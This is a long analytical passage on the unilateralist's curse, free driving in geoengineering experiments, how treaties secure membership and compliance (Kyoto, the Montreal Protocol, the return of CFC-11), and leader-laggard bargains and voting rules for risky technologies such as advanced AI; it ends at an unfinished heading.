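By 1859 many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but hardly any had. That year Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England because he thought a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The harm is clearer here than in any other historical case that Bostrom and colleagues collect. But Austin was not acting only for the common good, because he also wanted something to hunt.

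The *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb is a purer case of good intentions. It accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon, and judged that ending the secrecy was worth the risk.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He correctly guessed that other scientists were finding the same thing, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

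Rotblat acted partly because he feared what someone worse would do first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the same reasoning "benevolent preemption" in the race for artificial general intelligence. Each developer believes its rivals are less careful, so it hurries to get there before them, which makes the outcome more dangerous for everyone. The paper treats this as a unilateralist's curse, although the value of the step now depends on who takes it, unlike in the original model. Honest mistakes still play a part, because if five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

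### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for actors who are trying to serve the common good. Under this principle, an actor able to act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. Spoilers, who can block an action alone, should also become less willing to block.

The most obvious remedy is to share information. If five actors pool their estimates and act on the average, the chance that they take the harmful step (V* = −1) falls from 57.8 percent to 1.3 percent. But pooling takes time and may not end the disagreement, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes telling the others is the dangerous step. For example, Rotblat could not have asked his fellow physicists whether to reveal the chain reaction without revealing it to them.

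An actor can also discount its own estimate of a risky step's value without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth because they know that winning suggests they overestimated it. The actor can reason the same way. Its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others presumably thought the step was harmful. So it should assume that its own estimate is the highest when judging what the step is worth.

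Bostrom and colleagues work out how much actors should discount their estimates in a simple case. Before seeing any evidence, the actors assume that V* follows a standard normal distribution, so good and bad steps are equally likely. They all know how many actors there are and use the same threshold. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold is 1. The formula for the curse gives the effect of these thresholds.

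| Actors | Acts if estimate is above | Takes a harmful step (V* = −1) | Misses a good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |

Caution makes actors miss more good opportunities, so the thresholds balance that mistake against acting when they shouldn't. To calculate the thresholds, actors need to know the size of the group and put a number on the value of the step. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do either of these things, or the calculation itself.

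The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that informal discussions of the curse overlook how much it depends on naive behaviour. Suppose each actor sees a light that is green if the step seems good and red if it seems bad, and the light is right 75 percent of the time. An actor who sees green may reason that its choice matters only if the others all saw red, and decide to hold back. But if everyone reasons like this, it can't infer what the others saw from their inaction, so it should trust its green light after all. Actors can resolve this circularity by acting on a green light only some of the time.

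With fifteen actors, good and bad steps equally likely, and equal stakes either way, each actor should act about 15 percent of the time when its light favors acting. The group then takes 43 percent of harmful steps, instead of the 99 percent it would take if everyone always obeyed the light, and misses 18 percent of good ones. With more actors the right frequency falls, but these error rates hardly change, so the essay is right that the curse need not grow without limit.

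Even so, the group makes the wrong choice about 30 percent of the time, while any one of the fifteen, deciding for the whole group, would be wrong only 25 percent of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors cannot communicate, none of them can improve the outcome by abandoning the best shared strategy while the others keep to it. He added that the group could plausibly do better by giving its members different roles.

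An actor who defers to the group may still believe that the step is good but leaves the decision to someone else. The choice of decider can be arbitrary. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person may act. Nobody would accept this rule, but it would cut the chance of the harmful step among their five actors from 57.8 to 15.9 percent. A majority vote would cut the chance to about 3 percent. More realistically, actors can follow existing laws and customs. A group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for dangers after two studies that some people thought useful for making biological weapons. An actor who can't consult anyone can imagine a vote and go ahead only if it would expect to win, but this works best if the optimists realise that they are optimists.

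People may already discount their judgments to some extent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, in which individuals responded to the strategic effect of a unanimity rule. It also cites a study of US federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, in which firms largely avoided the winner's curse. Firms that bid often can learn from overpaying, but a government deciding once whether to take an irreversible step cannot learn this way.

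### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear whether the principle of conformity would have made the past better. Many advances that people now celebrate came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries wanted to stop. The 2013 version of the argument gives the example of Galileo. On a plain reading of the principle, he should have abandoned the theory that the earth goes round the sun when the Church told him to. The 2016 version gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them, he would probably have kept quiet.

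They first reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the greater number who failed. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the public. This second reply is convenient, because a maverick can nearly always think of a group that would agree with him.

Bostrom and colleagues' better reply, made in 2013, grants that unilateral action may have done more good than harm, and offers two possible explanations. The first is luck. The thousands of decisions to press ahead with science could amount to a single large bet on innovation that succeeded but could have failed, in which case the past gives no reason to reject the principle now. The second is that people used to defer far too much to authority, and the curse moved them closer to the right amount of independence. If they still defer too much, removing the curse alone would make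 matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this bias has weakened in science, where researchers now prize originality.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, disputes that last point. It argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further in most fields, because finding better ways to do things is already hard and dissenters still lose funding and promotion, and in some places their freedom or their lives. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should name the specific harm.

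The demand for specific harms is reasonable. The claim about weapons is weaker, because Rotblat and the staff of *The Progressive* meant well and acted alone on weapons technology. The essay's heroes are also poor tests of the model. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman rescued people from regimes whose aims they rejected, so they did not belong to a group that shared a goal and disagreed about the facts. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983, helped prevent an irreversible step. Only Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, fits reasonably well, and other hospitals could have tried his idea and dropped it if it failed.

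Letting actors decide independently does much more harm when mistakes can't be undone. Suppose in the model that half of all proposed steps are worth +1 and half −1, and that five actors are free to act on their own estimates. If harmful steps are permanent, the actors gain 0.21 per proposal on average, less than half of what was possible, while a single decision-maker would gain 0.34 and a majority vote 0.47. If people can reverse each harmful step after it has done a tenth of its damage, free action gains 0.47, more than the single decision-maker's 0.41 and almost as much as the vote's 0.48, so a vote may not be worth the trouble of holding.

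Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, reaches a similar division by a different argument. He accepts the model but notes that many institutions already allow for excessive optimism. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch such problems. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to pursue ideas that most people think worthless. In his view, the curse matters most for new technologies, for areas that governments regulate badly, and for disasters so rare that institutions have not learned to prevent them. His examples include leaded petrol, which governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control, and research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. He wrote that future AI would combine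 all three conditions.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. The mavericks have the better case when a step is reversible and others will check it before it spreads. The principle of conformity is strongest when a mistake is permanent and no later check exists, and treaties on dangerous technologies mostly cover steps of that kind. The principle also restricts only action, leaving people free to think independently. A commenter on the essay put it as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and the model supports this, because members of a group gain less from consulting one another when they all think alike.

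### When the actors want different things

Everything so far assumes a shared goal, but countries deciding how far to cool the planet may not have one. In 2015 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled countries that differ only in their ideal temperature. In his model, cooling is cheap and no country can undo another's. The country that wants the most cooling, the free driver, keeps going until the planet reaches that country's ideal temperature, and the others have to live with the result.

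The free driver differs from an actor under the unilateralist's curse because it has made no mistake, although in both cases one extreme actor sets the outcome for all. The free driver gets exactly what it wants, so it has no reason to discount its estimate. If other nations stopped it, it would feel cheated, whereas a nation that had overestimated the benefits of cooling would thank them once it knew the facts.

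Economists have tested Weitzman's prediction in laboratory games. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which each player starts a round with 150 tokens and can buy units of cooling at 4 tokens each. Everyone experiences the total cooling, and each player loses 10 tokens for every unit the total is above or below that player's ideal. In a group of six, two players want a total of 2 units, two want 6 and two want 10.

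A player who wants a total of 10 gains 10 tokens from each unit that brings the total closer to 10. Buying a unit costs 4 tokens, so such players keep buying until the total reaches 10. The others should buy nothing. The best total for the group is 6. Each unit beyond that, up to 10, gives the two players who want 10 a combined 20 tokens but costs the other four 40, plus the 4 tokens paid for the unit. Together, the six players would earn 716 tokens at a total of 6 and 620 at a total of 10.

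Abatayo and colleagues had 144 students in Bologna play in pairs, with each pair acting as one player. Half of the students could only cool the planet, while the other half could also pay to warm it again, which researchers call counter-geoengineering. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict*, ran a variant with 192 students in Wyoming. These students played individually in groups of three, with one player for each ideal, and had new partners in each of 20 rounds.

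| Experiment | Predicted cooling | Average cooling | Earnings as share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abatayo and colleagues, cooling only | 10 | 9.8 | 82% |
| Abatayo and colleagues, warming allowed | 6 | 6.0 | 34% |
| Cherry and colleagues, cooling only, equal wealth | 10 | 10.0 | under 80% |
| Cherry and colleagues, cooling only, unequal wealth | 10 | 9.2 | 82% |

Groups cooled too much in both experiments, but the teams that wanted the most cooling supplied a larger share of it in Bologna than in Wyoming. Their share was 86 percent in Bologna, close to the prediction, and only 64 percent in Wyoming. There, the player who wanted 10 units bought 6.4 on average, and the other two bought 2.4 and 1.2 instead of the predicted zero. The planet in this equal-wealth game therefore ended up as cold as theory predicts, so Cherry and colleagues' conclusion that free driving is milder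 than predicted holds only for the free driver's own behaviour. Unequal wealth reduced the total slightly. When only the largest single effort counted, cooling averaged 9.5 units. The free driver bought 9.1 units, and the other two spent money on cooling that had no effect.

Players in the Bologna game kept most of their starting money whatever happened, so the group would still have earned 75 percent of the maximum if nobody had cooled at all. Free driving was slightly better for the group, at 82 percent, but worse for the teams that wanted the least cooling. They earned about 70 tokens a round and would have earned 130 with no cooling.

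When players could also warm the planet, the average total fell to the ideal level, but the group's earnings dropped sharply. Theory predicts that players at opposite extremes will spend heavily to cancel each other out. They spent less on this than predicted, but they could not foresee one another's moves, and the total swung wildly. In Bologna it matched the ideal of 6 in only 4.4 percent of rounds, and in about 23 percent it was zero or below. The group lost 44 percent of the best possible earnings to these swings, twice as much as it lost to players' spending against each other. In Wyoming, groups that could warm the planet earned between 25 and 50 percent of the maximum, also less than theory predicts.

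If the free driver gains less than the others lose, they could pay it to stop. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested this with 264 students, including the 72 who played the original cooling-only game. They added two versions with binding offers. In the first, any team could offer to pay any other for a chosen level of cooling. In the second, only the teams that wanted less cooling could make offers, which they chose from a short menu, and each offer had to go to both of the two teams that wanted the most cooling. In groups of six, average cooling fell from 9.8 in the original game to 9.5 with free-form offers, a difference that could easily be chance, and to 8.2 with the menu. Total earnings rose by 3 percent with free-form offers and 8 percent with the menu.

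A deal could have left all six teams better off. Moving from 10 to 6 would cost the two keenest teams 64 tokens together, after savings on cooling, and would gain the other four 160. But each of the four would gain only 40, so no single team could cover the 64 and still come out ahead. Two had to pay, which let the other two free-ride. The teams also coordinated poorly. When they made at least two free-form offers to the keenest pair, all the offers went to the same team 36 percent of the time. Even in groups of two, where nobody could free-ride, only 28 percent of the free-form offers to the keener team would have left it better off, compared with 79 percent of offers from the menu.

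These experiments are limited evidence about governments, because the players were students playing for about €20 and the games left out side effects, sanctions, military threats and differences in power. None of the experiments let players negotiate in words with their rivals, as governments would. Talking might have helped them split the payments, but it might also have given them more to disagree about. Everyone knew exactly what each unit of cooling would do, so the games did not test how a free driver would behave if it were also wrong about the effects.

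## What makes it worthwhile for a state to join and stay?

A treaty on cooling the planet would restrain the free driver only if the free driver joined it, and international law does not require it to. A state can escape a treaty's burdens legally by refusing to join, or illegally by joining and then breaking its promises. Both happened with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement that capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, and promised to bring its emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 percent above the 1990 level, according to Barrett (2008) in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. Canada later withdrew from the protocol.

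### Staying out and cheating

Barrett considers it harder to get states to join a treaty than to get members to comply. The worst that a member can do to the others by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a credible threat harsh enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. Once a treaty has dealt with free riders, he writes, compliance enforcement "comes free of charge". Ensuring that members comply does not ensure that states join, because even if a norm obliges states to keep their promises, no norm obliges them to make any.

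This argument assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. In the earlier example with twenty countries, where the treaty settled at three members, a member that left openly would earn 0 instead of 0.5, but one that cheated in secret while the other two complied would earn 2. The difference is larger for weapons, because a secret cheater may gain a head start, while a state that leaves openly warns its rivals. For dangerous technologies, a reason to join therefore does not ensure compliance, and the treaty also needs a way to catch cheats.

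### Good behaviour or easy promises?

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends partly on why states usually keep their promises. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to comply. They admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, since there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they give several reasons to find it plausible. Governments don't have time to reassess the pros and cons of every commitment, so officials follow the rule by default. States also shape treaties to suit their interests and can decline to sign the ones that don't.

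Chayes and Chayes think that states also feel bound by law and react strongly when others break it. If no treaty had forbidden the Soviet Union to build a missile defence system, the United States would have responded to one with some limited military or political move. The same system built in breach of a treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, or the government may be unable to do what it promised. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes money, expertise and a working administration. A state that lacks these needs help more than punishment.

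In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but doubt that this proves much about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that these orchestras now play easier music. States can also choose easier commitments, so high compliance may only show that their treaties require little. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

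In one model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 percent holds if each state threatens to abandon the treaty for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to abandon it forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's payoffs, but deeper treaties would need heavier penalties under other payoffs too.

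One of their cases is oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Both camps can claim this success, since an inspector can check a tank far more easily than a discharge at sea.

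Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements have had little enforcement, notably the arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was changing. Still, a treaty that requires a state to give up a military or economic advantage it badly wants is deep by their definition, so high compliance with modest treaties is weak evidence that it would hold.

### Thresholds, trade and payments

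Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Until then no state is bound, so an early ratifier does not risk restraining itself alone. If the treaty in the twenty-country example required all twenty to ratify, each country would get 17.5 with the treaty and nothing without it, so all would join.

If one country refuses to join, the other nineteen would earn 16.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would rewrite the minimum-participation clause, and the holdout would earn 19. A country that foresees this stays out. Most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum, and Barrett infers that the clause usually helps willing countries to coordinate but does little to deter free riders. States can also ask for favours in return for ratifying. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon that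 their forests and other sinks absorb.

Trade restrictions go further because they penalize countries that stay out. Suppose, in the same example, that trade with each other country is worth 0.2 a year, and that parties and non-parties stop trading with each other. A country that joins still loses 1.5 through its own restraint, after counting the benefit to itself. It also gains trade with the parties and loses trade with the non-parties.

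| Other countries already in | Change in trade from joining | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.8 | −3.3 |
| 13 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 14 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| 19 | +3.8 | +2.3 |

A country prefers to stay out when only thirteen others have joined, but once fourteen have, every country still outside prefers to join. The prisoners' dilemma has become a coordination game that can end with all twenty countries joining or none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise find that linking trade to a global public good produces a coordination game at best. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications helps because, if the treaty takes effect only with fifteen parties, no country loses trade before there are enough members for each to prefer staying in.

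The threat also has to be believable. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in American elections, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett explains that the threat worked because it targeted the country that had broken the rules.

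The Kyoto Protocol's members could bar a violator from trading emission permits, but barring a large seller would have raised prices for every buyer, who would have objected. The main penalty was even weaker, because a country that exceeded its cap had to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period, under a new cap that the country itself had to agree to. Harsher trade sanctions might have had more effect, but they tend to be less credible, and governments that think the treaty is unfair may retaliate.

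Payments suit a state that would be worse off under restraint, because they can make up its loss. But the states that benefit may each leave the others to pay, as players did in the geoengineering experiments. The resulting shortfall can be large. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, an article on drug-resistant infections, puts the cost of containing resistance worldwide at $4 billion to $9 billion a year. By the end of 2022, donors had committed about $26.6 million to the international fund for this purpose.

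Badly designed payments can also reward the harm they are meant to prevent. Kyoto let rich countries earn credits by financing cuts in poorer ones, and many of the credits came from factories that destroyed HFC-23, a greenhouse gas they produced while making refrigerants. According to a study that Barrett cites, ending these emissions directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant.

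### How the Montreal Protocol combined them

The Montreal Protocol used all three devices. Two dozen countries negotiated it, chiefly to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. It could take effect only once eleven countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it took effect in January 1989.

The protocol bans trade between parties and non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them. It limits each party's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production, so a party cannot close its own factories and import instead. The trade ban was credible because keeping production from moving to non-parties served the parties' own interests. According to Barrett, the threat worked without the parties ever having to carry it out. The parties also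 planned to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, but dropped the idea when experts found it unworkable.

Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has covered poorer countries' costs of compliance. Rich countries pay according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and by July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion. Poorer countries also had later deadlines, though they had to reach the same end point. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* gives 1995 as the date by which developed countries phased out CFCs and 2010 as the date for the whole world.

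Industry had less reason to resist the Montreal Protocol because the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes, and the treaty created a new market for those by closing the market for CFCs. Membership grew from 46 initial ratifiers, including all the major producers, to every country in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

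The Montreal Protocol's payments and threat of trade restrictions seem to have mattered most for the countries that were not already willing to cut emissions. Downs and colleagues regard the protocol as a shallow treaty, because most of the cuts came before ratification and a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that polluters were already willing to make them. That is a fair description of the rich countries in the early years. It fits the later members less well, since many of them wanted money before they would join and risked losing trade if they didn't. Russia, which openly missed its deadline in the 1990s, also changed its behaviour in response to payments and the threat of trade restrictions.

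### The return of CFC-11

Universal membership did not end cheating. Every country had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to expand insulating foam, by 2010, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent.

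Their stations were far from any factory, but the measurements still gave some evidence of where the emissions came from. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

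A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down where the gas was coming from. They combined models of how air had travelled with frequent measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, a small island in southern Japan, where concentrations jump when the wind brings polluted air. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not trace the rest because large parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

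In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and took action against illegal production. According to two studies published in 2021, emissions from eastern China and worldwide had returned by 2019 to roughly their level before the rise.

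The episode supports Chayes and Chayes more than their critics. The most likely culprits were firms that the government had failed to control, and exposure followed by domestic enforcement stopped them without trade sanctions. But China gave up little by stopping them, since legal substitutes were available. The rise also went undiscovered for about six years, a delay that the ozone layer could withstand.

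### What AI lacks

An agreement on advanced AI would have few of these advantages. Industrial countries had reason to ban CFCs even if nobody else did, but a state may fall behind its rivals if it is the only one to stop developing AI. Chemical companies could also sell a substitute that did the same job as CFCs. The abilities that make an AI system dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable, so a safe substitute may be worth much less.

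Trade restrictions would be harder to use as well. Software crosses borders without passing through customs, and cutting off trade with the United States or China would hurt most of the countries that tried it. Restricting advanced chips is more promising because few companies can make them. Training an AI system also doesn't release a gas that stations in other countries can detect, and six years of secret work could decide a race.

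Dual-use technologies such as AI are harder to restrict than CFCs. Governments could phase out CFCs almost entirely, but hardly anyone wants to give up all the peaceful uses of AI. Because other states want those uses, a state that leads in the technology can offer them in return for restraint.

### A bargain between leader and laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such an offer. It takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology, partly through the IAEA.

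Two states start with different amounts of basic AI knowledge. In each period, each state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery is useful in itself, especially to a state that has it alone. At a point neither can predict, one more discovery yields "transformative" AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that reaches it first and a lasting loss to the other.

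Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the bargain, the race resumes permanently.

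Whether the leader and the laggard both accept a deal to share the leader's discoveries in exchange for the laggard not racing depends on how far apart they are. A laggard that is close behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries because it has little to fear from a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, both accept only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses when it is one behind, and the leader refuses when the gap is three or more.

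This narrow window appears only when basic discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell. If they are worth less, a distant laggard may give up, or the leader may share whenever the gap is large, to avoid the accidents a second research programme would cause. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second to a quarter of its original size, the window disappeared, because the leader no longer had enough to fear from a race.

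Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. If the leader pays cash instead, the laggard falls further behind each year until it is no longer a threat, and then the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and may refuse the cash from the start. Cash still works in some versions of the model, especially when discoveries come slowly, and in a few it works where sharing does not.

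The bargain can also survive if the leader cannot verify whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard would have to fund that research, could not openly use the results, and might be exposed by an accident. It already receives the leader's older discoveries for free. If transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating is not worthwhile.

In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The leader shares one piece of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule, and the deal ends if the leader misses a delivery. This deal can also hold, but it may collapse through bad luck if the leader has made no discoveries and has nothing left to share.

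*The IAEA Solution* therefore shows that an agreement can sometimes work without perfect monitoring, but not that it can work without any monitoring. In each version of the model, only one side's behaviour is hidden, and the bargain works only for some values of the costs and benefits. Secret research is least attractive when transformative AI is far away, so the bargain is likely to weaken as it gets closer. A government would also have to estimate the gap, which the model assumes both sides know at the outset.

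Sharing technology may spread the danger, since even older technology can help the laggard build what it has promised not to. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. The bargain also restrains only the laggard. The leader continues towards transformative AI, and if it has misjudged the risk, the laggard cannot use the deal to stop it.

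## Who should decide whether a risky step is taken?

A laggard that accepts Stafford and Trager's bargain leaves every later decision about risk to the leader. An agreement could instead give the laggard and other states a say in whether the leader takes its next step. The number of states that must approve affects both how much this protects them and how many good steps it prevents.

### From one approval to five

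In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, five actors judge a step's value with independent standard normal errors. Each actor has a 15.9 percent chance of misjudging the step, whether it is harmful (V* = −1) or good (V* = +1).

| Approvals needed | Group takes the harmful step | Group blocks the good step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one may act) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
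| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 (all must agree) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Under majority rule, the harmful step is taken only if at least three of the five actors mistakenly approve it. The chance that a particular three approve it while the other two reject it is 0.1587³ × 0.8413², or 0.28 percent. There are ten ways to pick the three, so the chance that exactly three approve is 2.8 percent. Including the cases where four or five approve brings the total to 3.1 percent.

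A majority is the best of these rules if good and harmful steps are equally common and the harm from a bad step equals the benefit of a good one. If the actors judge as well as before but the harm is more than 5.3 times the benefit, requiring four approvals is better. Requiring unanimity becomes better than requiring four approvals only when the harm is about 149 times the benefit. A step that could destroy civilization might meet that condition, but few others would.

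These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If half the variance of each error comes from a source that all five share, a majority approves the harmful step about 11 percent of the time instead of 3.1 percent. If all the variance comes from that source, all five always vote the same way, and every rule in the table gives 15.9 percent. So a vote among governments that all rely on the same climate model is a much weaker safeguard than it looks. Voting is most effective when their scientists use different data and reach a view before hearing everyone else's.

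### The price of a veto

International bodies often decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Governments like the rule because it protects them from decisions they oppose, but it also lets any one of them block a proposal that all the others support. In the Security Council, as Bostrom and colleagues mention, the Soviet Union used its veto in the early years to keep new members out of the United Nations, and Russia and China later used theirs to block resolutions on Syria. A government that has misjudged a proposal may give way if it learns that everyone else disagrees, but one that is protecting an interest has no such reason to yield and can demand something in return for its consent.

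A veto's effect on safety depends on what happens if the group decides nothing. If a treaty forbids a step until all five actors agree to allow it, one cautious actor can keep the ban in place. But if the step is allowed until all five agree to forbid it, the one actor who wants to take it can block the ban, and the chance of harm returns to 57.8 percent. States are mostly free to do anything they have not agreed to refrain from, so new technologies usually start out allowed.

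### Voting on the temperature

Voting can also settle conflicts of interest. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposes an assembly that would set the level of solar geoengineering for the whole world. Raising the level would take three quarters of the votes, and lowering it only one quarter. The asymmetry reflects his assumption that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, a ratio he admits is somewhat arbitrary. (A more cautious person might require four fifths, he says, and a less cautious one two thirds.)

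He proves that under certain assumptions the rule finds the level with the smallest total loss. In the Bologna experiment, two of the six players wanted 2 units of cooling, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Under the rule, all six would vote to go from 0 to 2, but only four would vote to go on to 6. That is fewer than the required three quarters, so the level would stay at 2. If a player loses 3 for each unit too many and 1 for each unit too few, the group's total loss is 24 at a level of 2, 32 at 6 and 72 at 10, the level the free drivers would choose.

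This rule requires no payments, which Weitzman thinks makes the problem easier to solve than cutting emissions, where governments must divide up a large bill. However, his proof requires that every person in every country lose the same amount for each unit of error in either direction. It also doesn't account for mistakes about what cooling does, only for differences in what people want.

Weitzman's proposal would probably fail because countries that can act alone would give up too much by joining. Votes would be in proportion to population, so India and China, with about 35 percent of the world's people, could together block any increase or order a decrease. The United States would have about 4 percent of the votes, although Horton and colleagues think it is one of two countries that could run a cooling programme against strong opposition. Weitzman himself calls the proposal naive and notes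 that there are very few precedents for binding international votes.

### Who gets a vote

The simplest electorate is everyone who could take the step alone. Bostrom and colleagues like this group because it is usually easy to identify, but they see several problems with it. Suppose three actors could take a step and two favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. It seems wrong to let those two overrule millions of people. Another option is to give a vote to everyone competent to judge the matter, but someone would then have to decide who is competent.

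A vote on a risky step should include actors who could have had the capability but gave it up because they thought the step was a bad idea. Suppose twenty states study a harmful technology (V* = −1), and those that judge it harmful stop developing it. On average, about three will carry on. If only the states still able to act could vote, they would approve the step unanimously, because every state that disagreed would be excluded. If all twenty voted, a majority would approve it less than once in ten thousand times. Excluding the states that stopped would also give cautious states a reason to keep dangerous programmes going.

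Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five nations that could geoengineer the planet, four of which agree to obey a majority vote. The fifth wants a vote but will go ahead if it favours the step, whatever the result. In the five-actor model, this nation raises the chance of the harmful step from 3.1 to 17.0 percent, slightly worse than letting a single nation decide for everybody. Taking away its vote does not change the figure, because if it favours the step it acts anyway, and if it is opposed, three of the other four must be in favour whether it votes or not. The reasons for excluding it are that it has not made the same sacrifice as the others, and that they can offer it a vote in return for a promise to obey the result.

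### What existing procedures can bind

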